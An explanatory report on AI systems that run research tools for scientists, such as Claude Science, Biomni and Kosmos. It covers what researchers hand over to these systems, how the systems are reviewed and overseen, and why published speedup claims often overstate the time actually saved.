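# AI systems that run research tools for scientists: effects on speed, oversight, verification and researchers' skills

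## What an orchestrating research system is and what a scientist hands over to it

An orchestrating research system is an AI system that plans an analysis and carries it out using databases, software and computing resources. A scientist describes the task in ordinary language. The system finds the data, writes and runs the code, manages the computing and returns figures and text. Two examples are Claude Science, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, and Biomni, which researchers at Stanford University and several partner institutions presented in 2025. Both began in biomedical research, where one question can require searching a dozen databases with different formats. The overview page of Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Science*, also lists physics, materials science and the social sciences as supported fields.

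Early users report large time savings. A speedup is the time a piece of work takes without the system divided by the time it takes with it, and it counts only if the quality is equal in both cases. Equal quality is hard to judge from outside because an analysis involves a series of decisions, and a scientist who hands over the work also hands over many of those decisions.

### The parts of the system

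A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write prose or computer code on request. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a piece of code, ordinary software executes it, and the result becomes input for the model's next action. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes Biomni as an agent that plans, executes code, inspects the results and updates its strategy until it meets the objective.

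One common action is a tool call, a structured request to run a particular function. To make the call, the model needs a description of the function. *TxAgent* (2025) presents an agent with 211 biomedical tools for answering questions about drug treatment. Each tool's description gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts, including each argument's data type and whether it is required.

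A connector links an agent to an outside database or program. A skill package, which Anthropic calls a "skill", is a stored set of instructions or code that an agent can reuse. Anthropic's *Connectors and skills* describes a skill as covering how to run a method, which tools to use and what to verify. Other companies also supply skill packages. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, has packaged its biology software this way, with a description of each program's purpose and required inputs so that an agent can prepare the inputs and run the program. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. A reviewer agent checks another agent's citations, numbers, code or figures.

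Claude Science combines all of these. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with access to more than 60 skill packages and connectors. The agent can start sub-agents and call on specialist agents that users have set up. A caption in the same announcement puts the number of databases alone at more than 60, so the first figure is only approximate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, the application runs on the Claude models that subscribers already have and adds scientific tools, database connections and computing.

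By default, the code runs on the researcher's computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the code can change and which internet hosts it can reach. Files stay on that computer, but, as Anthropic's *Core concepts* explains, any file content the model reads to answer a request goes to Anthropic as part of the conversation.

### One analysis, step by step

Single-cell RNA sequencing shows which genes are active in which cells by counting the RNA copies of each gene in thousands of individual cells. In one of the sample requests that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a researcher has such a dataset from the livers of adults and children and wants to explore it with a focus on the immune system. Suppose the researcher gives this dataset to Claude Science and asks which genes differ in activity between the adults and the children.

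The word "differ" in the request is ambiguous. A gene can look more active in children's livers because each immune cell makes more of its RNA, or because children's livers hold more of the cells that make it. These are different biological findings and need different analyses. If the researcher doesn't specify which one they mean, the system chooses for them.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude "might choose to propose a plan" next, before work with several steps. The researcher then approves it or asks for changes in the conversation, but cannot edit the text directly. At this step the researcher hands over the design of the analysis, so Claude chooses which comparisons to make and which other differences between donors, such as sex or illness, to adjust for. Someone reading the plan has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong.

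The system then collects data. The researcher's file may be enough, or the system may look for more samples to compare. The user can name a source; otherwise the model selects one from the available connectors. The built-in connectors to public databases are on by default, and once a user has enabled them they run without a permission prompt. Their queries appear in the conversation as code that the user can expand. The researcher hands over the judgement of which data are comparable at this step. If the children's samples came from one laboratory and the adults' from another, later statistics cannot fully separate the effects of age from those of the laboratory.

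Quality filtering removes damaged cells and other bad measurements. A widespread rule uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For some measure x, such as the number of genes detected in a cell, the MAD is the median of the distances |x − median(x)| over all cells, and the rule discards any cell for which

|x − median(x)| > k × MAD.

Somebody has to choose k and the measures. In a study of liver immunity, for example, a limit computed over all the liver cells together can remove neutrophils, immune cells that contain little RNA, as failed measurements. NYU Gencore's *Single-cell RNA-seq analysis with Scanpy*, a tutorial for doing this work by hand, tells the analyst to remove cells "only after inspection" of the data. A skill package can supply its own rule instead. Anthropic's *How to use the single-cell-rna-qc skill with Claude*, written for the company's earlier products, describes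 one that filters by MAD so that users need not write the code themselves. The scientist then leaves the definition of a bad cell to whoever wrote the package and to the model that loaded it.

After filtering, the usual workflow groups similar cells into clusters before comparing gene activity, according to the University of Virginia's *Recap* of a similar tutorial. This step again involves choosing how finely to divide the cells and which cluster to label "T cells". A coarse division can mix two cell types, making a difference in their proportions look like a difference in gene activity.

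The choice of statistical test can matter more than any of these. The question concerns children and adults, so the independent observations are people. The standard functions in the common software packages, however, treat each cell as an observation by default. Suppose three children and three adults each contribute m = 1,000 cells of one type, and a share ρ = 0.1 of the variation in a gene's activity lies between people of the same age group. A test that treats all the cells as independent then understates the variance of each group's average by a factor of

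1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.1 ≈ 101,

which makes the standard error about ten times too small. The test will return a long list of "significant" genes, many of which only distinguish these particular six people. The alternative is to add up the counts within each person and compare three people with three. That yields a much shorter list, perhaps an empty one. The analyst must also correct for the number of genes, because 20,000 tests at the usual 5 per cent level produce about 1,000 false positives even where nothing differs. Both versions run without an error message and both end in a presentable table.

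If the dataset is too large for the laptop, Claude Science writes a batch script and, once the researcher approves the remote job, submits it to the laboratory's computing cluster or to the laboratory's account with the cloud company Modal. Approving the job also means accepting which software versions the script uses and whether it analyses every cell or a random subset, and either can change which genes end up on the list.

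The figure for such an analysis usually plots every gene by size of difference and strength of evidence, with some genes labelled. The system picks the cut-offs and the labels, which influences what a reader will remember. The researcher can ask for changes in plain language, such as a logarithmic axis, and the agent edits its own code. The code, the software environment, a plain-language description and the full message history stay attached to the figure.

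The last step is an automatic review. Anthropic's *The reviewer* describes an agent that re-reads the responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran, and looks for mismatches. It can catch a result that was never computed, a number that contradicts its source file, or a citation that does not support its claim. The main agent then corrects the work or explains why the finding does not apply. The reviewer does not rerun the analysis or judge whether the method suited the research question, though it can flag a conclusion that does not follow from the method. Anthropic's description leaves unclear whether it would flag a claim about children in general that rests on a cell-by-cell test, since the problem could be seen as either the choice of method or the conclusion drawn from it. A researcher who relies on this review also hands over the decision about what to check.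 Automatic review is on by default for Max, Team and Enterprise subscriptions and off by default for Pro.

Permission requests give the researcher little control over these choices. Claude Science shows a permission card when it needs a new kind of access, which Anthropic's glossary lists as running code, running a job, or reaching a network host, a folder, a connector, a saved credential or the application's own settings. In an optional "auto mode", the software can allow some connector calls without a card. These controls protect data, money and machines. The list does not include choosing a filtering threshold or a statistical test, so the researcher learns of such a choice only if the plan mentions it, the system reports it, or the researcher reads the code. Anthropic's documentation shows which controls exist, but not how often working scientists read the plan or open the log.

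### How Biomni differs

In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide their system into an environment and an agent. To build the environment, they used a language model to extract the tasks, tools and databases used in the 100 most recent papers from each of the 25 subject categories of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. This comes to 2,500 papers, although the abstract gives the figure as tens of thousands. Human experts then verified the tools. The resulting environment contained 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

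The agent first retrieves the tools that seem relevant to a request, then writes a step-by-step plan, carries out each step as code and revises the plan as results come in. Code allows loops and conditions that a chain of single tool calls cannot easily express. On eight biomedical tasks, the full system achieved an average relative improvement of 20.4 per cent over a version that took one action at a time. A typical task took between 6 and 24 steps. For the large online databases, a language model also translates the plain-language query into the database's own query language, so the researcher no longer words the search itself.

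Biomni resembles Claude Science in its broad design but has different safeguards. Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*, an entry in a catalogue of research tools, warns that the open-source version runs the model's code with system privileges by default. Claude Science confines such code to a sandbox. Biomni users can read the plan, watch each step and intervene, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), which also reports that the system still struggles with nuanced clinical judgement and deep biological synthesis. The start-up Phylo has run the public service since it split off from Stanford in September 2025. The service's reviewer agent checks for more than Anthropic's does, including scientific errors, incorrect use of data and missing limitations. It runs only on request unless the user turns on automatic review, and Phylo's *Ask a second agent to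 critique a completed Biomni response* tells users to treat the outcome as "a critique, not a certification".

### What these systems are not

A chatbot answers in text, and the scientist does the analysis. Jure Leskovec, one of Biomni's creators, told Stanford University (2026) that "a carpenter without tools is just a carpenter who can talk". Many chatbots can now run some code or search the web, which makes them less distinct from orchestrating systems. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026), a comparison of systems that build biomedical datasets, used a web research mode of Claude that wrote long reports but could not produce data files. It paired this mode with a coding agent that ran the recommended steps. An orchestrating system still differs in practice because it has access to the laboratory's data and computers and keeps a lasting record of the work.

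AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, takes a protein's sequence and returns a predicted shape. A scientist decides what to predict and what to do with the result. Claude Science offers AlphaFold2 as a skill package alongside Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3, so the scientist can also leave the choice of predictor to the system. That choice can affect where data goes, because the AlphaFold2 package sends the protein sequence to a public server unless the user supplies certain files. This may matter to a laboratory with an unpublished protein.

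A fixed software pipeline runs the same steps in the same order on every dataset, with thresholds that a person set in advance, so its faults are also consistent. Because Huang and colleagues built Biomni to work without predefined templates, two similar requests may lead to different analyses. A skill package restores some consistency, and Scripps AI Enablement's *Run first-pass QC on a single-cell RNA-seq dataset* recommends Anthropic's filtering package to anyone who wants the same thresholds across runs.

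Systems at the other end are meant to do research with no human direction beyond a goal. Edison Scientific's Kosmos comes close. *Self-Driving Datasets* describes a loop in which it generates hypotheses, runs code against databases and the literature, refines the results and writes a report. How close an orchestrating system comes to this depends partly on the request. One researcher asked Biomni only whether a set of sensor files held "biologically meaningful thermogenic patterns", and left the rest to the system. Orchestrating systems date back to at least 2023, when chemists connected language models to chemical software and laboratory equipment in Coscientist and ChemCrow.

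### Distinctions that matter for judging the results

Provenance is the record of which data, code, settings and instructions produced a result. In Claude Science, the record for each saved version of a file includes the conversation, a script, a log of every command, the software environment and the reviewer's findings. The script and the log can differ, and Anthropic tells users to trust the log. Reproducibility means getting the same result when someone runs the same code on the same data. Good provenance helps with this but does not guarantee it. deriva-ml's *Reproducibility*, a chapter from the manual of a tool for recording computational runs, treats the two as separate questions. That tool also pins the version of the data. Claude Science's record has no separate entry for data versions, and a live database may return different rows a year later.

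Validity is whether the analysis supports the scientific conclusion. An analysis can have the other two properties without being valid, as Biomni's sensor study shows. The 458 files came from glucose monitors and temperature sensors worn by 30 people. Biomni inferred meals from spikes in glucose, compared temperatures before and after, and reported an average rise of 2.19°C, with individual values from −0.11°C to 15.56°C. Huang and colleagues present the variation between participants as a sign of divergent metabolic types. But body temperature does not rise by 15°C after a meal. A sensor that came off and went back on, or that moved between cold air and warm skin, seems a likelier explanation for the highest values. Rerunning the code would produce the same 15.56°C, and a perfect log would only show where the number came from. So verification, the work of finding out whether a result is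 correct and supports its conclusion, needs someone who looks at the number and knows that it cannot be a change in body temperature.

Largely the same people used to do research, check it and take responsibility for it, but these systems separate those roles. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, has used Claude Science to write long review articles. Sub-agents extract findings from thousands of papers, others draft the sections, and reviewer agents check accuracy and citations. Agents now do most of the work and much of the checking, though his team is working with domain experts to improve the reviewers. People remain responsible for the results. Anthropic tells users to verify results before relying on them, and Phylo asks for a qualified human to review the conclusions of important work. Oversight is a responsible person's ability to understand, question, correct and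 stop delegated work. Clicking "allow" on a permission card exercises only a little of that ability. The best-known threat to oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

Oversight in turn depends on skill formation, the process by which people learn to do and judge research without the system. Scientists can lose an ability through lack of practice (deskilling), as might happen to a bioinformatician who stops choosing statistical tests. They can also fail to gain an ability because the system did the work that would have taught it (non-acquisition). The Scripps guide touches on this when it suggests having Claude write the filtering code from scratch, instead of using the ready-made package, to teach a student how the code works. Experienced scientists can be in the student's position too. One user whom Anthropic quotes on its product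 page welcomes analyses that "simply wouldn't have been feasible for me as a non-computational biologist". That user has to judge the output without having learned the computational skills behind it.

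## What the speedup claims measure

Claims that these systems do months of research in days compare how long the system ran, which its logs record, with how long a person would have needed for the same work, which is usually an estimate.

Besides equal quality, a sound speedup figure needs both times to cover the same task. Someone must have measured the time without the system. The time with it must include the hours a researcher spends checking and correcting the output, as well as any runs that led nowhere. In symbols,

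speedup = T / (n × r + c),

where T is the number of hours the work takes without the system, n is the number of runs it takes to get a usable result, r is the length of one run and c is the time spent checking and correcting.

The Biomni analysis in which body temperature appeared to rise by 15°C after a meal took 40 minutes, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni*. Jure Leskovec estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more. Dividing 60 hours by 40 minutes gives a speedup of 90. But if the user had needed three runs and then ten hours of checking, the speedup would have been 60 / (3 × 2/3 + 10) = 5.

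The table lists the main claims and who supplied the figure for how long the work takes without the system. Two of the systems, Robin and Co-Scientist, search the scientific literature and propose hypotheses. The non-profit FutureHouse built Robin, and its spin-off Edison Scientific later released Kosmos. Google built Co-Scientist. Nature published papers on both Robin and Co-Scientist in 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced the Co-Scientist paper on May 19.

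| System and task | With the system | Without it | Source of the "without" figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Science, genetic analyses of glioma | about one-tenth of the earlier time | no hours given | Stephen Francis, a user |
| Claude Science, long review articles | about ten now drafted | up to two years each | Jérôme Lecoq, a user |
| Biomni, 450 sensor files | 40 minutes | 60 hours or more | Jure Leskovec, a co-creator |
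| Kosmos, one full run | up to 12 hours | 6.14 months | average guess of seven test users |
| Robin, reading 551 papers | about 30 minutes | 540 hours | FutureHouse, the developer |
| Co-Scientist, one hypothesis in microbiology | 48 hours | about ten years | history of the original project |

### Where the baselines come from

Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, studies how inherited genetic variants affect the risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. His estimate is based on experience, because his group did this work before it had Claude Science. But a group that repeats a kind of analysis often has cleaner data and a better idea of what to expect than it had the first time, which would save time with any tool. Anthropic published the estimate in its launch announcement but does not say how many hours the work took before or after the group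 had Claude Science.

Lecoq's two-year figure is the slow end of a range, and probably includes time his team spent on other things. Anthropic gives no start-to-finish time for any of the new reviews, so nobody can calculate the speedup. The time for the new reviews would also have to include building the 20 or so skill packages that his method uses, though that work is spread across ten reviews.

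Leskovec's 60-hour estimate has a different problem. The user had asked Biomni to "find interesting and plausible hypotheses" in the data, a task with no clear end point. One person might stop after a day and another after a month, so the estimate depends on when Leskovec assumes a person would stop.

Edison Scientific has explained its estimate for Kosmos in more detail than the others. The company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), describes a poll of early users. Each user supplied a research objective, the company ran Kosmos on it, and the user then guessed how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. The technical report, also titled *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), gives the average as 6.14 months with a standard deviation of 2.49. With only seven answers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.8 to 8.4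 months. That interval reflects only how much the seven guesses differed, so it does not account for a mistake that all the users made.

Rodriques and Hinks call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and offer two other grounds for their figure. One is a tally of what Kosmos does in an average run, which includes reading 1,500 papers and carrying out 166 data analyses. The company assumes that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis, and works 174 hours a month:

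(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 707 / 174 ≈ 4.1 months.

This sum measures activity. Reading another 1,500 irrelevant papers would add 375 hours. A specialist who already knew the field might need only 150 of the papers, which would reduce the total to about 2.1 months. The assumed reading speed matters just as much. For Robin, FutureHouse estimated 540 hours for reading 551 papers, according to AI Directory, a website that summarised a news report on the system. At that speed, about an hour per paper, the Kosmos total would be about 10.5 months.

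Rodriques and Hinks also use the six-month estimate to question a common way of rating AI systems, by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, put that length at a few hours for GPT-5. But the 166 two-hour analyses in the company's tally, many of them run side by side, are not the same as one 332-hour task. Kosmos does more than run separate analyses, because it has to carry results from one round of work to the next, but neither the poll nor the tally measures how well it does this.

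The company's best evidence is three of the seven discoveries in the technical report, which repeat earlier human findings. Rodriques and Hinks estimate that the original work took about four months in each case, though they acknowledge that they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. They also argue that Kosmos could not have drawn on the original findings, because these were either unpublished or came out after the training data of its language models ended. But their own list of discoveries shows that one of the findings, on how nerve cells connect in different species, appeared in a preprint before the cut-off. Kosmos did not open the preprint during the run.

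### Whether the two times cover the same work

The figures in *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) give a speedup of about 1,080 times, but only for reading. The reading was one part of a search for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The Robin system proposed 30 candidates for a first round of tests. People chose five of them, treated cells from the retina and measured how well the cells took in tiny beads, which stood in for the waste that such cells normally clear away. Robin then analysed the measurements and proposed further drugs. It did not speed up the laboratory work. Ghareeb and colleagues add that the data analysis agent relies heavily on prompts written by experts, so the total time should include those experts' hours.

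The claim about Co-Scientist compares even less similar things. Buntz (2025), in *6 ways AI reshaped scientific software in 2025*, reported that it had "independently replicated decade-long research in 48 hours". In that research, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. They found that these pieces take tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and use them to enter new hosts. According to Horizons' *Large language models*, the team gave Co-Scientist its research question, the introduction to its paper and its list of references. The team had not published its results because of a pending patent. Co-Scientist ranked the team's own explanation first.

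Co-Scientist replicated the team's hypothesis but ran none of the experiments that tested it, which were also part of the decade of work. A fair comparison would set the 48 hours against the time the team took to arrive at its hypothesis. The team had also chosen the question with hindsight. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that the test needed questions his laboratory had already explored. Someone using the system on an open problem doesn't know which question has a good answer, and has to test several hypotheses to find the right one.

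Researchers also dispute how much of the answer was already in print. *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, cites a New Scientist report that the team had given the system related work it had already published, a 2023 paper on how the same elements take phage tails. At the time, the team thought that the elements could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. It later discovered that they also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explains how the elements reach other species. Penadés accepts that all the pieces were public and says that the system put them together.

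This weakens the claim of independent discovery, but Co-Scientist was still useful. The researchers had the same information and took longer to connect it, perhaps because they assumed a limit that did not constrain the system. Penadés also reported that the system's four other hypotheses all made sense, and that his laboratory had begun work on one it had never thought of. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI system could combine existing information into new knowledge, but she urged caution and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

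### Whether the quality is equal

Edison Scientific had experts audit 102 statements that Mitchener and colleagues took from three Kosmos reports they considered representative. The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements. They marked a statement "supported" if their own analysis or literature search agreed with it, and "refuted" if they got a different result. If an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded, the company clarified it and asked again, so some of the judgments apply to the clarified wording rather than to what Kosmos wrote.

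The experts supported 79.4 per cent of the statements overall. They supported 85.5 per cent of those based on data analysis, 82.1 per cent of those from the literature and 57.9 per cent of those that interpreted or combined results. These percentages are consistent with counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 statements in the last group, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent.

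Rodriques and Hinks describe the overall figure as the accuracy of Kosmos's "conclusions", but most of the 102 statements were individual results. A scientist's conclusions look more like the interpretations, which had the lowest accuracy. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators found that it often overstated its claims. Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several analyses. If there are five, each with an 85.5 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only 46 per cent of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. Human reports contain errors too, but the audit had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether Kosmos is less accurate than the scientists whose time it is supposed to save.

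One of the reproduced findings allows a more direct comparison, because Kosmos received the same measurements of brain chemicals in cooled mice that a human team had analysed. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates of the change almost exactly matched the team's (R² = 0.998), and it reached the same main conclusion. Kosmos also claimed to rule out a competing explanation. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

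Robin's analysis found that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, increased the retinal cells' uptake of the beads 7.5-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Uptake rose in both analyses, but a laboratory might make different decisions after a 75 per cent increase than after a 650 per cent one. In this type of experiment, the analyst has to decide which particles count as healthy single cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that people make this choice differently. They can run ten analyses of the same data and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but would not correct a choice that all ten runs made in the same way.

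Early users of Claude Science describe both gains and losses in quality. Lecoq told Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, that its reviews cover much more of the literature than human-written ones and make each fact easier to trace to its source. But the software could not read papers behind paywalls and needed more work on judging the quality of each study. Lecoq also thinks people are better at connecting distant ideas. These reviews are therefore a different product from the human-written ones that used to take up to two years.

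### Checking and failed runs

Kosmos runs without supervision, but someone has to read its results. According to Mitchener and colleagues, an average report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. At the audit's error rate, 15 to 21 of these would be wrong. Each claim links to its code or source, but no automatic method can reliably identify which claims are accurate, new and important. The company calculates that people would need 707 hours to do the same work, which gives a speedup of about 59 times. If an expert spent an hour on each claim, half the time the company allows for a single data analysis, the speedup would fall to between 6 and 8 times, which would still be a large gain.

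Failed runs reduce the speedup further. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes" and that the company often runs it several times on the same objective. Each run cost $200 at launch. Longer runs are more likely to go off track, and users cannot redirect a run partway through. Different runs may also reach different findings, and small changes in the wording of the objective can send them in different directions. For a discovery about Alzheimer's disease, Mitchener and colleagues let Kosmos go through 35 rounds but decided that its report after round 8 was more coherent. They rewrote the titles and summaries themselves and had Kosmos produce a final report from those. People therefore helped to select and shape the seven published discoveries, and the six-month estimate does not subtract the time this took.

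Scientists also have to check Claude Science's output. Lecoq told Mackenzie that it occasionally made mistakes, so his team had to check its reviews carefully, even though reviewer agents had already gone over the citations. Many of the reviews are more than 100 pages long. Francis's group independently validated its results, which is good evidence of their quality, but Anthropic does not say whether the one-tenth figure includes the hours this took. Early testers asked for a "replication" button that would make the system re-examine its own output, and Francis said this noticeably improved accuracy. Claude refused to answer several of his group's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its biosecurity rules.

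Data from software companies show how checking can grow. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted up to May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The person who reviews code is often not the one who wrote it, so a developer can honestly report saving time while a colleague loses some. The same could happen in a laboratory where a student runs the system and a supervisor checks the results, though the Faros data cover only software teams.

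### Why people misjudge their own speedup

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment that compared programmers' beliefs about their speed with their actual speed. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

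This design meets most of the requirements for a sound figure. The researchers fixed the tasks in advance, so nobody could inflate the results by splitting one task into three. Other programmers normally reviewed the code before it went into the project, which kept the quality similar. The recorded time included the original work and any corrections after review. It also included abandoned attempts, because the clock ran until the task was finished.

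Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. That is a speedup of about 0.84 (1/1.19), while the programmers believed it was 1.25. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a cut of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

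The programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. They reported their own time on each task, so their error did not come from losing track of time. The Kosmos users had a harder comparison to make, because they had to imagine months of work on a question they had never answered by hand. Survey figures such as OpenAI's roughly 1.9-fold speedup also rely on imagined comparisons.

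The trial shows that self-estimates can be wrong even about whether a tool saves time, but it does not justify dismissing claims of larger speedups. The programmers were wrong by a factor of 1.19 / 0.80, or about 1.5. If Francis were wrong by the same factor, his tenfold speedup would be nearly sevenfold. His error could be larger, since he is comparing whole projects rather than tasks of about two hours, but he would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for the gain to be a loss.

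There are also reasons why scientists might gain more than these programmers did. Becker and colleagues stress that their result applies to experts working on large projects they knew very well, with strict quality standards. Earlier studies tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers more, and a biologist who rarely writes code is closer to that group. The programmers also used AI tools from early 2025, well over a year older than Claude Science, and only 44 per cent had used Cursor before.

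METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. According to *Vibe Coding*, METR found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers than in the original group, and described its evidence as "very weak" because of selection effects. Such effects are hard to avoid in this kind of trial because participants have to agree to do some of their work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI may refuse, or may leave out the tasks where they need it most, and the results would then underestimate the benefit. The follow-up therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the speedup from current tools, even for programmers.

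### Analyses that nobody would have done

Those who claim speedups argue with good reason that some analyses would never have happened without these systems. A ratio of times cannot capture this benefit, because there is no earlier time to compare with. Francis told Mackenzie that Claude Science often suggests the three next steps he was already considering, plus a couple he hadn't thought of. Many ideas lead nowhere, but his team finds this out much faster. If the team tests ten ideas where it used to test three, it may work as many hours as before and still learn more.

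Mitchener and colleagues similarly argue that Kosmos's main value lies in searching widely enough to find true and interesting things, even if it isn't always right. Their best example is its finding, from mouse data, that a family of protective genes becomes less active with age in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. The researchers who had collected and studied the data had not noticed this. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in another group's mouse data, and four of five further analyses found support for it in human tissue. Edison's own agent ran those analyses, and the company was still testing the finding in the laboratory when it announced Kosmos.

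Even so, counting such work as hours saved would be wrong. Suppose an analysis takes 60 hours by hand and 12 hours with the system, including checking. A laboratory that never did it by hand presumably thought the result was worth less than 60 hours of its time. If it does the analysis now, it must think the result is worth at least 12. The benefit is therefore between zero and 48 hours, whereas counting the fivefold speedup as time saved would put it at the full 48.

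That calculation assumes that time was the only obstacle. For a biologist who cannot write code, the obstacle was a missing skill, and the result may be worth far more than 60 hours. But that biologist also cannot check the code, so the checking time depends on finding a colleague who can.

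## From time saved on a task to faster research

Analysis is one part of a research project, so making it ten times faster makes the whole project much less than ten times faster. Scientists also have to choose a question, obtain samples, run experiments and write up the results. If those steps take as long as before, they soon account for most of the time the project still takes.

### The arithmetic of a partial speedup

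Let p be the share of research time that a scientist delegates, s the speedup on that share, and v the time spent checking the output, as a share of the original total. Then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + v).

The denominator adds the time for work the scientist keeps, the time for delegated work at its new speed, and the time spent checking. Checking time is left out of s because v already counts it. Without v, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run with more processors.

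Suppose a project takes 100 working days and the scientist delegates 38 of them, so p = 0.38. A system that is ten times faster turns those 38 days into 3.8. The project now takes 65.8 days, an overall speedup of 1.52. Even if the system took no time, the other 62 days would remain, and the speedup would be 1 / 0.62 = 1.61.

Checking reduces the speedup further. The instant system saves 38 days. If checking takes a quarter of that time, or 9.5 days, then v = 0.095 and the speedup is 1 / (0.62 + 0.095) = 1.40. If checking took all 38 days, there would be no speedup.

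Beyond a certain point, how much work the scientist can delegate matters more than how fast the system does it. With no checking, increasing the speedup on the same 38 days from tenfold to a hundredfold only raises the overall speedup from 1.52 to 1.60. Delegating 60 days instead of 38, still at ten times the speed, raises it to 2.17. So we can't infer much about a laboratory's overall pace from a large figure for one task, such as the months of work that Kosmos's maker says it does in a day, unless we also know p and v.

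The formula counts working time and assumes that the project's tasks don't change. The finishing date can move by less than the working time saved. If a scientist analyses earlier data while waiting six weeks for cells to grow, faster analysis doesn't make the project finish sooner. The benefit can also be larger than the formula implies if the scientist spends the saved days on analyses that the original plan had no room for.

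### What scientists delegate

To use the formula, we need to know which research tasks scientists hand over to AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude*, published on November 5, 2026, offers some evidence. Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff led the study, which combines records of product use with a survey and an economic model.

A Korean-language summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), describes the method. The main sample was 207,049 research sessions from August 2 to September 30, 2026. Of these, 128,914 were in Claude's general chat and office-work products and 78,135 were in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The team included only sessions from personal subscriptions and left out Claude Code sessions that a program had started without a user taking part. Scientists who use Claude through a university or company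 account may work differently.

To protect privacy, the team had a language model label the sessions and kept only the labels. One classifier labelled each session as scientific research or not. Another assigned it to a field, a subfield and a task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 318 subfields. Althoff and Cristian Alamos had built SciNet with the help of a language model, modelling it on the US Department of Labor's descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They validated it with several thousand papers and a collection of laboratory protocols. SciNet also includes estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task.

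The team tested the classifier on 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known labels. It chose the right field for 83 per cent of them, the right subfield for 74 per cent and the right task for 69 per cent. About half of the transcripts still contained wording from their own labels, which made them easier to classify. Among the rest, accuracy on tasks was 64 per cent. According to the PyTorchKR summary, the study's correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when the team kept only the 60 to 62 per cent of sessions where the classifier was most confident.

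An error rate of about one in three is too high for conclusions about individual tasks, but it matters less for conclusions about broad categories. If the classifier confuses two kinds of statistical analysis, the session still counts as data analysis. Errors that go mostly in one direction would matter more. For example, a scientist might start a session by discussing what could explain a result and then ask for a plot. If the classifier usually labelled such sessions as data analysis, the study would undercount work on ideas. The check on high-confidence sessions wouldn't necessarily catch this, because the classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

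The study groups the tasks into eight categories. The table compares four of them with the time researchers spend on each, according to SciNet.

| Type of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

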